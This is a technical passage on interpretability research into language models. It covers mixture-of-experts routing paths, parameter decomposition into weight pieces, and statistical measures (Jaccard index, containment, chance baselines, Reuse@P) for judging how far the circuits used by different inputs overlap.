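Mixture-of-experts models, which include many current language models, have coarser gates. Each mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single MLP block with several separate MLPs, called experts, and a small router that scores them for each token. Only the few highest-scoring experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores. An analyst can see exactly which experts processed each token by saving the router's selections during an ordinary run.

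*Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2026) defines an expert path as the sequence of experts a token passes through across the layers. Several experts usually run in each layer, so the path includes only the one with the highest score.

This simplification can separate tokens that the layer treats almost alike. Suppose the router gives experts 3 and 8 weights of 0.51 and 0.49 for one token, and 0.49 and 0.51 for another. Both tokens get nearly the same mixture, but their paths differ. Saving all the chosen experts with their weights is safer. Experts that share a number in different layers also have no special connection to each other.

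In a model with 24 layers of 16 experts each, a token could take about 10²⁹ paths. Gu and colleagues report that tokens cluster into a small fraction of them. Some common paths mostly process punctuation, and others mostly process names, expressions of time, or verbs such as "said" and "explained".

The clustering is looser than it sounds. In a sample of about 7 million tokens, the paths had an entropy of 22.20 bits, equivalent to 4.8 million equally common paths. The sample can't contain more than 7 million different paths, so its measured entropy can't exceed about 22.7 bits. Most tokens probably shared their full path with few others or none. Any sample of 7 million tokens would also cover only a tiny fraction of 10²⁹ paths.

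Matching whole paths has the same weakness as counting shared paths in a ReLU network. If two similar tokens had a 90% chance of going to the same expert in each layer, independently of the other layers, their paths would be identical 39% of the time through 9 layers and only 8% of the time through 24. Comparing them layer by layer would still show that they go to the same expert in about 90% of layers.

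Gu and colleagues also trained models in which blocks of four consecutive layers share one router. This lowered the entropy to 21.14 bits and raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 47.5% to 49.6%. In another experiment, they briefly trained a model with shared routers, identified its most common paths, and allowed only those for the rest of training. With 500 paths it scored 48.9%, about the same as the 48.7% it reached without restrictions, and with 10 paths it scored 46.2%. A model can evidently learn to work with a few hundred paths, but this doesn't mean that an ordinary model, trained without such a limit, relies on so few.

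### Control and content

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, looked at 500 occurrences of the colon in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 48 mixture-of-experts layers. Some colons came before a type in Python code, some introduced text, and some separated hours from minutes. Although the token was the same, each use had a visibly different bundle of paths.

To find out what separates such uses, they split the residual stream at each layer into two parts. The router calculates its scores as

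s = Rᵀh

where h is the token's vector in the residual stream and R is a matrix with one column per expert. Only the part of h that lies in the space spanned by those columns can affect the scores. Ye and colleagues call this part control and the rest, which is at right angles to it, content. The split follows from the router's weights and requires no training. A change to the content can't alter which experts the router picks in that layer, although the chosen experts still process both parts.

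They applied the split to six models with between 7 and 106 billion parameters and 32 to 128 experts per layer. They then trained simple classifiers, or probes, to predict a token's highest-scoring expert from either part:

| Probe reads | Expert in the same layer | Expert in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Control | about 99% correct | about 35% correct |
| Content | about 67% correct | about 65–75% correct |

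A probe can predict a layer's choice of expert from the content two times out of three, even though the content can't influence that choice, so a probe can do well with information that has no effect on the outcome. Ye and colleagues conclude that each layer must recompute control from what was content before. They also say that the control part holds almost no information about the next choice. That seems too strong, because the probe predicted the next choice from the control part 35% of the time, while a uniform guess among 32 or more experts would be right at most about 3% of the time.

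In all six models, information about the text's language and the token's identity and position was mostly in the content. The imbalance was largest in the middle layers. This could explain why earlier studies found only weak links between these properties and the choice of expert.

The researchers ran about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish through gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and grouped tokens that took identical paths through layers 8 to 16. One group contained the English word "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Chinese term for blood lipids and the Spanish word for fat.

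A more systematic test compared groups based on control with groups based on content. In each layer, the researchers sorted the tokens into 32 clusters using only the control part or only the content part, then grouped tokens that fell into the same clusters from layer 8 to layer 16. An automatic judge found at least 95% of the groups interpretable in both cases, so interpretability alone would not have distinguished them. But ten tokens drawn from a control group included 4.3 different tokens on average, while ten from a content group included only 1.1, so the content groups were mostly repetitions of one word.

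These results cover only tokens that share their path with other tokens. The researchers didn't test whether moving a token to another path changes the model's output.

### Several jobs inside one expert

Tokens on the same path may still undergo different computations, because each expert is a whole MLP with many neurons. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) examined what sends tokens to a given expert. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the 20 features that best predicted routing to that expert, then sorted descriptions of all the features into about 50 topics.

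Each expert's 20 features fell under 11.3 topics on average in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, and under 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE-1B-7B, a smaller open model. Twenty features picked at random would cover about 16.6. Experts are therefore somewhat more coherent than a random collection, but far from having a single subject.

Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, unrelated subjects seldom come up at the same token, so they can share an expert without interfering with each other, just as circuits that are rarely active together can share neurons. Second, training usually penalises the model for using some experts much more than others. If a batch covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each subject over many experts to use the experts equally. This second reason wouldn't apply to dense models, which have no experts to balance. It also depends on small batches, so it may not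 explain sharing in OLMoE, which trained on batches of 4 million tokens.

A path through several experts can cover far fewer topics than any one of them. Suppose one expert handles 11 of 50 topics, and an expert in the next layer handles 11 of the same 50, chosen independently. On average, the two would share only 2.4 topics, so tokens that pass through both would have much more in common than tokens that share only one expert. This reduction depends on routers in different layers sorting tokens differently, which fits the finding that control changes from layer to layer.

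A router's choices still leave out much of the network, including the attention heads, which perform most of the known computation on the Mary and John sentence. Some models also have a shared expert that processes every token, and a path doesn't include it. Two tokens sent to the same expert may use mostly different neurons. The penalty for uneven use can also send similar tokens to different experts, which may then learn some of the same operations. To check either possibility, an analyst has to trace the neurons inside the experts with an attribution method.

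### Splitting the weights into pieces

Parameter decomposition can be applied to attention layers as well as MLPs, and to models that have no router. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced a version called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces plus a small remainder:

W = Σ over c of u_c · v_cᵀ + Δ

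Each piece measures how much of the incoming vector lies along one direction, v_c, and writes a corresponding amount along another direction, u_c. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, so the method can separate computations that share neurons through superposition.

For every token, a second neural network gives each piece an importance score g between 0 and 1. A score of 0 means that removing the piece, wholly or partly, should leave the model's output unchanged. A score of 1 means that the output depends on it. The pieces and the scores train together:

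1. Run the original model on some text and save its predictions.
2. Multiply each piece by a factor m between its score g and 1. A piece with a score of 0 can receive any factor from 0 to 1, while a piece with a score of 1 keeps its full strength.
3. Choose these factors in two ways, at random and by searching for the combination that does the most damage.
4. Adjust the pieces and scores so that the predictions stay close to the original ones, with as few important pieces per token as possible.

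The search for the most damaging factors is the adversarial part. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the method's predecessor, used only random factors.

The unimportant pieces have to be removable in *any* combination. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so neither would count as necessary in a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once. Removing only one shifts the logit by 5, so both count as important under the stricter test.

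Without the stricter test, the method could also reproduce the right output by creating a separate piece for every training example and using only that piece. These pieces would look like circuits with no overlap, but they would provide no information about the network. Under the stricter test, the other pieces would also be partly active and would make the output wrong.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They provided 38,912 pieces, of which the decomposition used about 10,000. An average token needed 205:

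| Layer | Pieces in use | Needed by an average token | Share of the pieces in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| All | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

These 205 pieces don't reproduce the model perfectly. Keeping only the pieces with a score above zero raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training compute. The decomposition also resisted only weak adversaries. After 20 steps of searching for damaging factors, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, compared with 67 for a model with all its weights at zero. Complete resistance may not be desirable, since a strong enough adversary can combine harmless noise from unused pieces until it changes the output, but nobody yet knows how much resistance is enough.

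The pieces have some advantages over other units for comparing inputs. Most query and key pieces in layer 1 have weight in every attention head, so they can represent a computation that several heads carry out together. The number of pieces in use also hardly depends on the number available. When Bushnaq and colleagues provided between half and four times the original number, the decomposition used about 6,500 to 7,000, by a slightly different count. With transcoders, the number of features in use grew almost in step with the number available. Two inputs that share a feature in a small transcoder may therefore have separate features in a larger one, even though the model is the same.

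Some pieces still do two unrelated jobs, one when the incoming vector points along v_c and another when it points the opposite way. A participation profile should record the sign of a piece's activity to show which job it is doing.

### Six pieces or 150

After "The princess lost", the four-layer model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the circuit for this one prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a new set of importance scores on the prompt, again with adversarial factors. The result had 150 pieces and two main pathways:

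- Pieces in the layer 0 MLP respond to "princess". Pieces in the layer 3 attention then carry the information that she is female to the next token, "lost".
- Pieces in the MLPs of layers 0 and 2 respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely.

When the researchers left out the adversary, they got a circuit of only six pieces, nearly identical to the strongest pieces in these two pathways. With everything else removed, the six pieces gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model does. But when an adversary could partly restore the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six pieces can produce the answer alone, but they don't suppress computations that would lead to other words. Many of the remaining 144 pieces presumably help suppress them.

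How much two prompts appear to overlap depends on which of the two circuits is compared. For "The prince lost", where the model predicts "his", the adversarial method found 160 pieces. Of the 150 pieces it found for the princess, 95 recur in the same positions, which gives a Jaccard index of 95/215 = 0.44. The non-adversarial method found six pieces for each prompt, with none in common. Yet the two pieces that respond to "lost" in the prince's non-adversarial circuit also appear in the princess's adversarial circuit.

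The large circuits are probably the better guide, but they are also incomplete. When an adversary varied the pieces outside the prince's circuit, the probability of "his" fell from 0.512 to 0.383.

The strict test can also help compare inputs. If one prompt needs the set of pieces S₁ and another needs S₂, a model that keeps the pieces in either set should answer both prompts correctly. An analyst can check this before interpreting the overlap. If the model fails on one prompt, that prompt's circuit left out something that keeps the other prompt's pieces from interfering.

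### Grouping pieces across layers

Each piece belongs to a single weight matrix, but most computations run through several. To connect the pieces, *Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* calculates the Pearson correlation between the importance scores of every pair of pieces over many inputs, links pieces whose scores rise and fall together, and divides the resulting graph into clusters.

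Here is an invented example with three pieces and four tokens:

| Piece | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, in layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, in layer 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| C, in layer 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A and B have a correlation of 0.99 and would be grouped together, although they are two layers apart. A and C have a correlation of 0, even though token 2 needs both.

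On artificial models with known circuits, the method recovered the right groups. On small language models, it found clusters that span several layers and seem to have consistent functions, such as tracking the main entities in a text or handling verb tense. These descriptions of their functions come from the inputs that activated each cluster most, so they are hypotheses for later experiments to test.

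Bushnaq and colleagues have a different clustering method, which looks for the grouping that gives the shortest description of which pieces are active. They seldom used it because they found most pieces understandable individually. One cluster they mention responds mainly to left angle brackets and includes pieces from attention layers 1 and 2. It is part of the circuit that closes the bracket in "< u , v >".

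Two pieces with correlated scores may not exchange any information, because they can be necessary on the same tokens but belong to separate chains. Correlation also misses any piece that every token needs, because its score is constant. The shared core, which contributes most to the overlap between inputs, can therefore drop out of the clusters. An analyst should list such pieces separately before clustering the rest.

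The number of pieces that enter the clustering also depends on the training settings. In a toy network, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* recovered the right pieces only when the penalty on importance was neither too low nor too high. With a low penalty, several pieces jointly handled one feature, while a high penalty split a single mechanism into many pieces. The researchers could recognise the best setting because they already knew how the toy network worked, but nobody knows this for a language model.

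### Active but not needed

The three kinds of record are most reliable about different things.

| Record | What "off" means | What "on" means |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU gates | The neuron adds exactly nothing on this input | The neuron passes on a value, which may be tiny or may cancel out |
| Router choices | The expert doesn't run for this token | The expert runs, whether or not the answer depends on it |
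| Importance scores | A trained estimate that the output doesn't depend on the piece | A trained estimate that it does |

A part that a gate or router switches off contributes nothing to that run, but a part that is switched on may or may not matter. The right answer may also depend on a gate staying closed, so forcing it open in an experiment could change the output.

In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) tested whether an active expert is needed by setting its output to zero. They trained small models with 1,024 very simple experts in each layer. When they zeroed one active expert in a model given the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", the probability of "brain" fell from 15.6% to 3.9%.

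In another test, they blocked the router from choosing a particular expert, so the next-best expert took its place. Blocking an expert for words about time lowered the probability of such words by 34%. Blocking one for numbers had no effect, because the router rarely chose it on the test prompts. Blocking a random expert also had no effect, but any one of the 1,024 experts picked at random would seldom have been active. A fairer comparison would block other experts that were active on the same prompt.

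Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish a weight component's activation, which is how strongly the incoming vector engages it, from its importance, and an analyst can compare the two. Because of superposition, many more components are active than important. A component can also have a strong effect in its own layer that later layers cancel.

Importance can also be ambiguous. The general scores use KL divergence, so they include shifts in probability between wrong answers. The separate scores for the princess prompt avoid this because they are based on only one word.

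Substitutes are harder to handle. Suppose either of two pieces, A and B, is enough to produce the right answer. If A is marked as important, every permitted combination contains A and gives the right answer, so B can have a score of 0. The reverse is equally possible. Because training favours fewer important pieces, it tends to leave one of them out. Two prompts that use both pieces could then appear to use different ones, if A scores high on one prompt and B on the other. To check for this, an analyst can fix A's score at 0 on both prompts and retrain the remaining scores. If B then scores high on both, the difference came from the scoring.

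## Measuring how much two inputs share

The stricter circuits for "The princess lost" and "The prince lost" have a Jaccard index of 0.44. To interpret that number, an analyst also needs the index for each layer, which would show where the circuits overlap, and a baseline from two unrelated prompts under the same settings.

### An example with four layers

Suppose a network has four layers of 100 units each. For each of two prompts, the analyst keeps the 10 units with the highest attribution scores in each layer.

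| Layer | Units in common | Jaccard index | Containment | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 5 of 10 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 5 of 10 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1 of 10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| All | 19 of 40 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

In layer 1, the two sets share 8 of their 12 distinct units, so the Jaccard index is 8/12. Containment divides the number of shared units by the size of the smaller set, which gives 8/10. Jaccard values often look low to people who expect a percentage of shared units. For example, when two prompts share half of each prompt's units, the index is 0.33.

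The pooled index of 0.31 does not reflect how the prompts start out similar and end up almost entirely separate. Two prompts that shared 5, 5, 5 and 4 units would have the same pooled value.

Two random sets also share some units. If one set contains a of a layer's n units and the other contains b, then on average

units shared by chance = a × b / n

Here that is 10 × 10 / 100 = 1, so layer 4 is exactly at chance. Random sets of this size share five or more units only about once in 1,500 draws, so layers 2 and 3 are well above it. The last column of the table rescales the count so that chance is 0 and identical sets score 1:

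(shared − expected) / (largest possible − expected)

For layer 2, this is (5 − 1) / (10 − 1) = 0.44.

The chance level rises with the size of the circuits. If the analyst kept 50 units per layer instead of 10, random sets would share 25 of them and have a Jaccard index of 0.33, the same as layers 2 and 3 in the table.

Two prompts' circuits can easily overlap more than random sets of units do, because some units score highly on almost any prompt. Comparing each prompt with prompts from an unrelated task, under the same settings, shows how much of the overlap comes from these units. Two paraphrases of one prompt can provide an upper baseline, since even their circuits rarely match completely.

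### One cut-off for the whole network

Suppose the analyst instead keeps the 40 highest-scoring units in the whole network, and scores tend to be larger near the output. Each prompt might then keep 2 units in layer 1 and 30 in layer 4. Random sets would share 9 units in layer 4, for a Jaccard index of 0.18. In layer 1 they would almost never share any, and the index could only be 0, 0.33 or 1. The index could therefore rise from layer 1 to layer 4 just because the analyst kept more units in layer 4.

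Keeping the same number of units in every layer solves this problem, but in layers that contribute little it adds units that hardly matter for the prompt. If the analyst needs a single cut-off for other reasons, the profile should include the number of units kept and the chance level for each layer.

### Circuits of different sizes

The Jaccard index is also low whenever one circuit is much larger than the other. Li and Subramani found a circuit of 173 neurons in Gemma 2 2B for ARC Challenge, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The circuits for their five other tasks had an average of 2,574 neurons and shared an average of 63 with the ARC Challenge circuit. These averages give a Jaccard index of about 0.02. Even if the larger circuit contained all 173 neurons, the index would be only 0.07.

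Containment for the ARC Challenge circuit is 63/173, or 0.36. By chance it would be about 0.01, because 2,574 neurons are about 1% of the model's total. The circuit therefore shares far more with the others than its Jaccard index suggests. However, one of the five other tasks, ARC Easy, raises the average because it consists of easier questions from the same collection.

Containment is the share of the smaller circuit's units that also belong to the larger one. It can be high even when the two circuits differ greatly, since the larger one may include thousands of units that the smaller one lacks. Its chance level is the larger circuit's share of the network, so a circuit with 40% of all units will contain about 40% of any random smaller one.

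### Weighting units by their scores

Both measures count a unit that dominates the answer the same as one that barely made the cut-off. A weighted version of the Jaccard index uses the attribution scores themselves:

weighted overlap = Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ) / Σ max(aᵢ, bᵢ)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the sizes of unit i's scores on the two prompts, rescaled to add up to 1 for each prompt.

Suppose the single shared unit in layer 4 has 60% of the total score on both prompts, and nine other units, different for each prompt, divide the remaining 40%. The numerator is 0.6 and the denominator is 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.4, so the weighted overlap is 0.43. The unweighted count of shared units in this layer is only at chance level, even though the prompts share its highest-scoring unit.

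The analyst can estimate the chance level by shuffling one prompt's scores among the layer's units, recomputing the overlap, and repeating this many times. Weighted overlap depends less on the cut-off but is more sensitive to errors in the scores, because one inflated score can dominate the result. It also ignores signs, so a unit that supports the right answer on one prompt and opposes it on another would count as shared unless the analyst treats positive and negative scores as separate entries.

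### Consistency across many inputs

For a whole task, comparing every pair of prompts is slow. Li and Subramani instead use Reuse@P, which measures how much of a typical input's circuit consists of units that recur across the task:

Reuse@P = average over inputs i of |S_P ∩ C_i| / |C_i|

C_i is the circuit for input i, and S_P is the set of units that appear in at least P% of the inputs' circuits. If an input's circuit has 70 units and 60 of them are in S_P, that input contributes 60/70 ≈ 0.86.

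Reuse@50 can be high even when two inputs share only a little over half of their units. If every input uses 100 units chosen at random from the same 180, each unit appears in about 56% of the circuits, so Reuse@50 is 100%. But two inputs share only about 56 units, and their Jaccard index is about 0.38.

Reuse@P can also miss groups of inputs that share a circuit. Suppose a task has three equally common kinds of prompt, where prompts of the same kind have identical circuits and prompts of different kinds have no units in common. Each unit then appears in only a third of the inputs, so Reuse@50 is 0. Trying several values of P helps, because Reuse@30 would be 100% here.

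### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani applied these measures to Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.2-3B, the instruction-tuned versions of both, and Qwen3-4B. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge. For each task, they traced 1,000 inputs, kept the top 10% of units for each input, and built a task circuit from the units kept for at least half of the inputs. They held out another 200 inputs per task to test the effect of removing the circuits.

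Removing many units from a model usually hurts it, whichever units they are. Li and Subramani therefore compared each task circuit with an equally large random set of the same kinds of unit from outside the circuit:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model

If the full model scores 90%, and accuracy falls to 70% without the random set and to 20% without the circuit, the necessity is (70 − 20)/90 ≈ 0.56.

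The specificity gap measures how much more a circuit matters for its own task than for others. It is the drop in a task's accuracy after removing its own circuit, minus the average drop after removing each of the other five tasks' circuits.

| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Neurons, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median Reuse@50 | 88.6% | 3.9% | 78.4% | 4.5% |
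| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 29.4 | 5.4 | 26.8 |

Component circuits are consistent within a task but hardly specific to it, while neuron circuits are specific to the task but vary within it. When Li and Subramani replaced activity with averages instead of zeros, the EAP-IG gap was 1.6 points for component circuits and 36.1 for neuron circuits, so the contrast doesn't depend on the kind of ablation.

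The average Jaccard index between two tasks' EAP-IG component circuits was 0.56, but the index between their neuron circuits was near zero for almost every pair of tasks. The exception was the two ARC tasks, whose neuron circuits had an index between 0.35 and 0.56, depending on the model and method.

Consistency also depends on how strict the threshold is. Under EAP-IG, average component reuse fell to 60.8% at P = 85 and 38.5% at P = 100. Neuron reuse was below 2% by P = 75. In OLMo-2-1B, which has public training checkpoints, component Reuse@95 was between 44% and 67% during the first 32 billion tokens of training, then fell to 26% or less for most of the rest.

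Some failures are not visible in the averages. Removing the IOI neuron circuit left accuracy on IOI unchanged. Circuits for Boolean logic had low necessity for both kinds of unit, partly because some models were not far above chance on that task even before the circuits were removed.

### How much of the overlap comes from MLP blocks

MLP blocks are about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B but between a quarter and a half of the components in its EAP-IG task circuits. Two circuits that both contain a disproportionate share of MLP blocks will overlap even if the blocks in each are picked at random.

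Li and Subramani's counts are detailed enough to estimate this effect. Llama-3.2-3B has 672 attention heads and 28 MLP blocks. The circuit for addition includes 29 heads and all 28 blocks, so it contains every MLP block that any other task's circuit uses. The last column of the next table applies the a × b / n formula separately to heads and blocks.

| Task circuit | Components shared with another task's circuit, on average | Expected if all components were equally likely | Expected with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks |
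|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 26 | 5 | 20 |
| IOI | 28 | 5 | 17 |
| ARC Easy | 34 | 5 | 16 |

Most of the overlap for addition therefore comes from the kinds of component in the circuits. For ARC Easy, the kinds of component leave about half of the overlap unexplained, so its circuit tends to contain the same particular components as the other circuits.

The effect is stronger in Gemma 2 2B, where the top 10% of components is 24 components and the model has 26 MLP blocks. Any two circuits of 24 MLP blocks must share at least 22, which gives a Jaccard index of at least 22/26, or about 0.85. The circuits for Boolean logic and IOI in the Gemma models can even be identical, but this does not show that the models evaluate logical expressions in the same way as they choose between Mary and John.

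This imbalance also affects the ablation tests. The random control for addition in Llama-3.2-3B can't contain any MLP blocks, since the circuit already has them all. The circuit's necessity may therefore partly reflect the loss of MLP blocks in general. Removing most of a model's MLP blocks would presumably ruin performance on nearly any task, which would keep the specificity gap small. In the two Gemma models, RelP selects more attention heads, and its component circuits have specificity gaps of 13 to 14 points, compared with about 1 for EAP-IG.

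Some task circuits clearly share more components than their composition would produce by chance. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appear in all six task circuits, and 14 of them are MLP blocks. If each circuit's MLP blocks were chosen at random, only about three would appear in all six.

The other three shared components are attention heads. Head 10 of layer 4 sends 76% of its attention from the last token to the marker at the start of the text, where heads commonly attend when they have nothing to contribute. Head 18 of layer 15 attends mostly to the body of the prompt and favours the tokens that matter for the task, such as the digits in addition and the names in IOI. Head 21 of layer 9 divides its attention between the start marker and the body of the prompt. Li and Subramani take this as preliminary evidence of general-purpose machinery. They did not analyse what the 14 MLP blocks do.

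### Features and a second attribution method

One might expect learned features to combine the consistency of components with the specificity of neurons. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B, using sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 features for each of its 26 layers.

| Unit | Average Reuse@50 | Specificity gap, as a share of the full model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 91–100% on every task | −0.2% |
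| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| Features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Features behaved much like neurons. Most of the difference in reuse came from addition, where reuse was 4% for neurons and 41% for features. Feature circuits averaged 226 units, about a tenth of the 2,242 in neuron circuits. Autoencoders with four times as many features hardly changed reuse on the three tasks where this was tested.

The IOI results suggest one reason for low reuse. Removing the 256 features that recurred in at least half the prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top 10% of features made the right name far less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. The model could therefore process two prompts with different names through the same steps and still use few of the same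 features to determine the answer.

The measured overlap also depends on the attribution method. For the same model and task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, and the neuron circuits 0.16. Circuits for two different tasks, both traced with EAP-IG, overlapped more, at 0.56. Overlap between circuits from different methods is therefore a poor measure of how much two inputs share.

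### Do shared components mean a shared algorithm?

Earlier studies often treated shared components as evidence that two tasks use the same procedure. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared IOI with the Colored Objects task in GPT-2 Medium. A Colored Objects prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one. The two circuits shared 25 of the 32 attention heads that appeared in either one, a Jaccard index of 0.78.

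These circuits contain no MLP blocks, so a shared reliance on them can't explain the overlap. The model has 384 heads, and random sets of the same sizes would share about two heads. The seven heads that differ have identifiable roles. In IOI, inhibition heads reduce the mover heads' attention to the wrong name. In Colored Objects, content gatherer heads pass information about which object the question is about to many of the same mover heads.

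The strongest evidence for a common procedure came from an intervention. The inhibition heads were active on Colored Objects, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of only the wrong ones. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make the circuit behave as it does on IOI, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. The later heads also responded as expected from the IOI circuit. The count of 25 heads couldn't have shown a common procedure, since it would be the same if the heads did something different on each task.

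In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) found that circuits can share many neurons yet perform different functions. They trained a small transformer to edit strings of symbols and found a neuron circuit for each of ten operations. Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its first and last symbols, and shifting its first symbol to the end overlapped more, with indices of 0.36 to 0.42 and containment of about 0.60. Yet the circuit for reversing got 96% of reversals right, 1% of swaps and none of the shifts.

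Part of that failure may come from the test. Mondorf and colleagues fixed the neurons outside a circuit at their averages from the circuit's original task, which may have pushed the model towards the original operation. Even so, the results don't support the idea that the pairs with the most units in common are the most interchangeable. The circuit for repeating a string could also copy one with 90% accuracy, but the copying circuit could not repeat strings, so replacement may work in only one direction. The Jaccard index can't show this because it is the same in both directions.

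Li and Subramani argue that such studies need to check whether the shared components are needed for every task. Merullo and colleagues partly address this by noting that the circuit for a task about comparing years shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit. But that comparison used GPT-2 small and a circuit published in another study. The best control would trace an unrelated task in the same model, with the same method and cut-off.

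### Language and arithmetic

In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) varied the wording and the task separately. They used EAP-IG to trace ten tasks in five models, with 500 prompt pairs per task, and kept the top 2.5% of edges. Some tasks asked for the answer to a calculation written in digits or in words. Others asked the model to spell out the same expression without calculating it, or to name the operation that comes first. Four tasks tested language, including verb agreement.

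The Jaccard indices were mostly low. They were higher between calculations in digits and calculations in words, and between spelling out an expression and converting it back. The circuits for calculating an expression and for spelling it out were not especially similar, even though their prompts contained the same expressions. The overlap therefore depended more on the task than on the symbols in the prompt.

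Kisako and colleagues also ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. They transferred only the choice of edges and took both the clean and the corrupted activity from the new task. The table gives some of the faithfulness scores for Qwen3-8B.

| Circuit found on | Run on calculation | Run on spelling out | Run on first operation | Run on verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.01 |
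| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| First operation | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.57 | −0.06 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 1.13 |

Kisako and colleagues conclude that language and arithmetic circuits are largely separate. The calculation circuit supports this, since it is useless for verb agreement. The verb-agreement circuit is less clearly separate. It scores 0.24 on calculation, which is 40% of the calculation circuit's own score and the same as the score of the circuit for finding the first operation. On the first-operation task, the verb-agreement circuit does almost as well as the calculation circuit.

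Some of these scores may come from edges that help with nearly any prompt. Running only the edges common to all ten circuits would test this. The first-operation task was also easy to score well on because the main experiments considered only the first token of the answer. When Kisako and colleagues scored the complete answer in Qwen3-8B, most of the language circuits did worse on it.

Kisako and colleagues also found that some circuits transferred well despite a low Jaccard index, so edge counts can mislead. They suggest that a few shared edges may account for much of the transfer. Weighting the overlap by edge score could test this without running the model again, because EAP-IG has already scored every edge.

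### What an overlap figure supports

With a suitable baseline, a high overlap supports the claim that a particular method gives high scores to the same units on both inputs, but it doesn't establish that those units do the same thing on both. For example, head 9 of layer 9 in GPT-2 small receives different signals on ABBA and BABA prompts.

Low overlap is also weak evidence that the network performs different computations on two inputs. Overlap can be low because the attribution scores are noisy, one circuit is much larger than the other, or the units are so specific that each name or number has its own.

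Overlap is more useful for predicting side effects. In Li and Subramani's experiments, removing one task's component circuit usually hurt performance on the other tasks about as much as on that task, while removing a neuron circuit mostly hurt performance on its own task. Someone who plans to edit or disable part of a model can therefore treat high overlap as a warning that the change will affect other inputs too.

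## Where in the layers inputs share and separate

The depth at which two prompts share units can suggest why they share them. They might share early units because they contain the same words, or late units because they call for the same kind of answer. Sharing units in the middle layers more likely means that both prompts require the same intermediate results.

Researchers have measured overlap by depth for several kinds of input and found it in different layers. Translations of one text share features mainly in the middle layers. Questions with the same wording share more in the early layers. Judging tasks share components in the middle and late layers, while grammar and reasoning tasks share some connections at every depth.

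### Translations of one text

Anthropic asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same core features for smallness and opposition became active in all three languages. They triggered features for largeness, which the model then turned into a word in the language of the question.

To find out how general this is, the researchers had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. They recorded which transcoder features became active anywhere in each text, then calculated the Jaccard index for each pair of languages in each layer. As a baseline, they did the same for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

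That baseline controls for features that respond to almost any text, but not for features that depend only on the subject. Texts on the same subject that aren't translations of each other would be a stricter control.

Translations shared the most features in the middle layers, while features near the input and output were largely specific to one language. This fits with the model having to combine tokens into words near the input and choose a word in a particular language near the output. The French word "contraire" (opposite), for example, is split into several tokens, and the model has to combine them before it can use the word's meaning.

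Anthropic also reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The difference was especially clear for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, where the two languages use different scripts, so words with the same spelling can't explain much of the difference. But each model has its own learned features, and differences between the two sets could account for part of the gap.

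The paragraph experiment counts every active feature, regardless of how much it influences the model's output. In the attribution graphs for the "small" prompts, the parts that the researchers labelled multilingual contain 27 features. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three pruned graphs.

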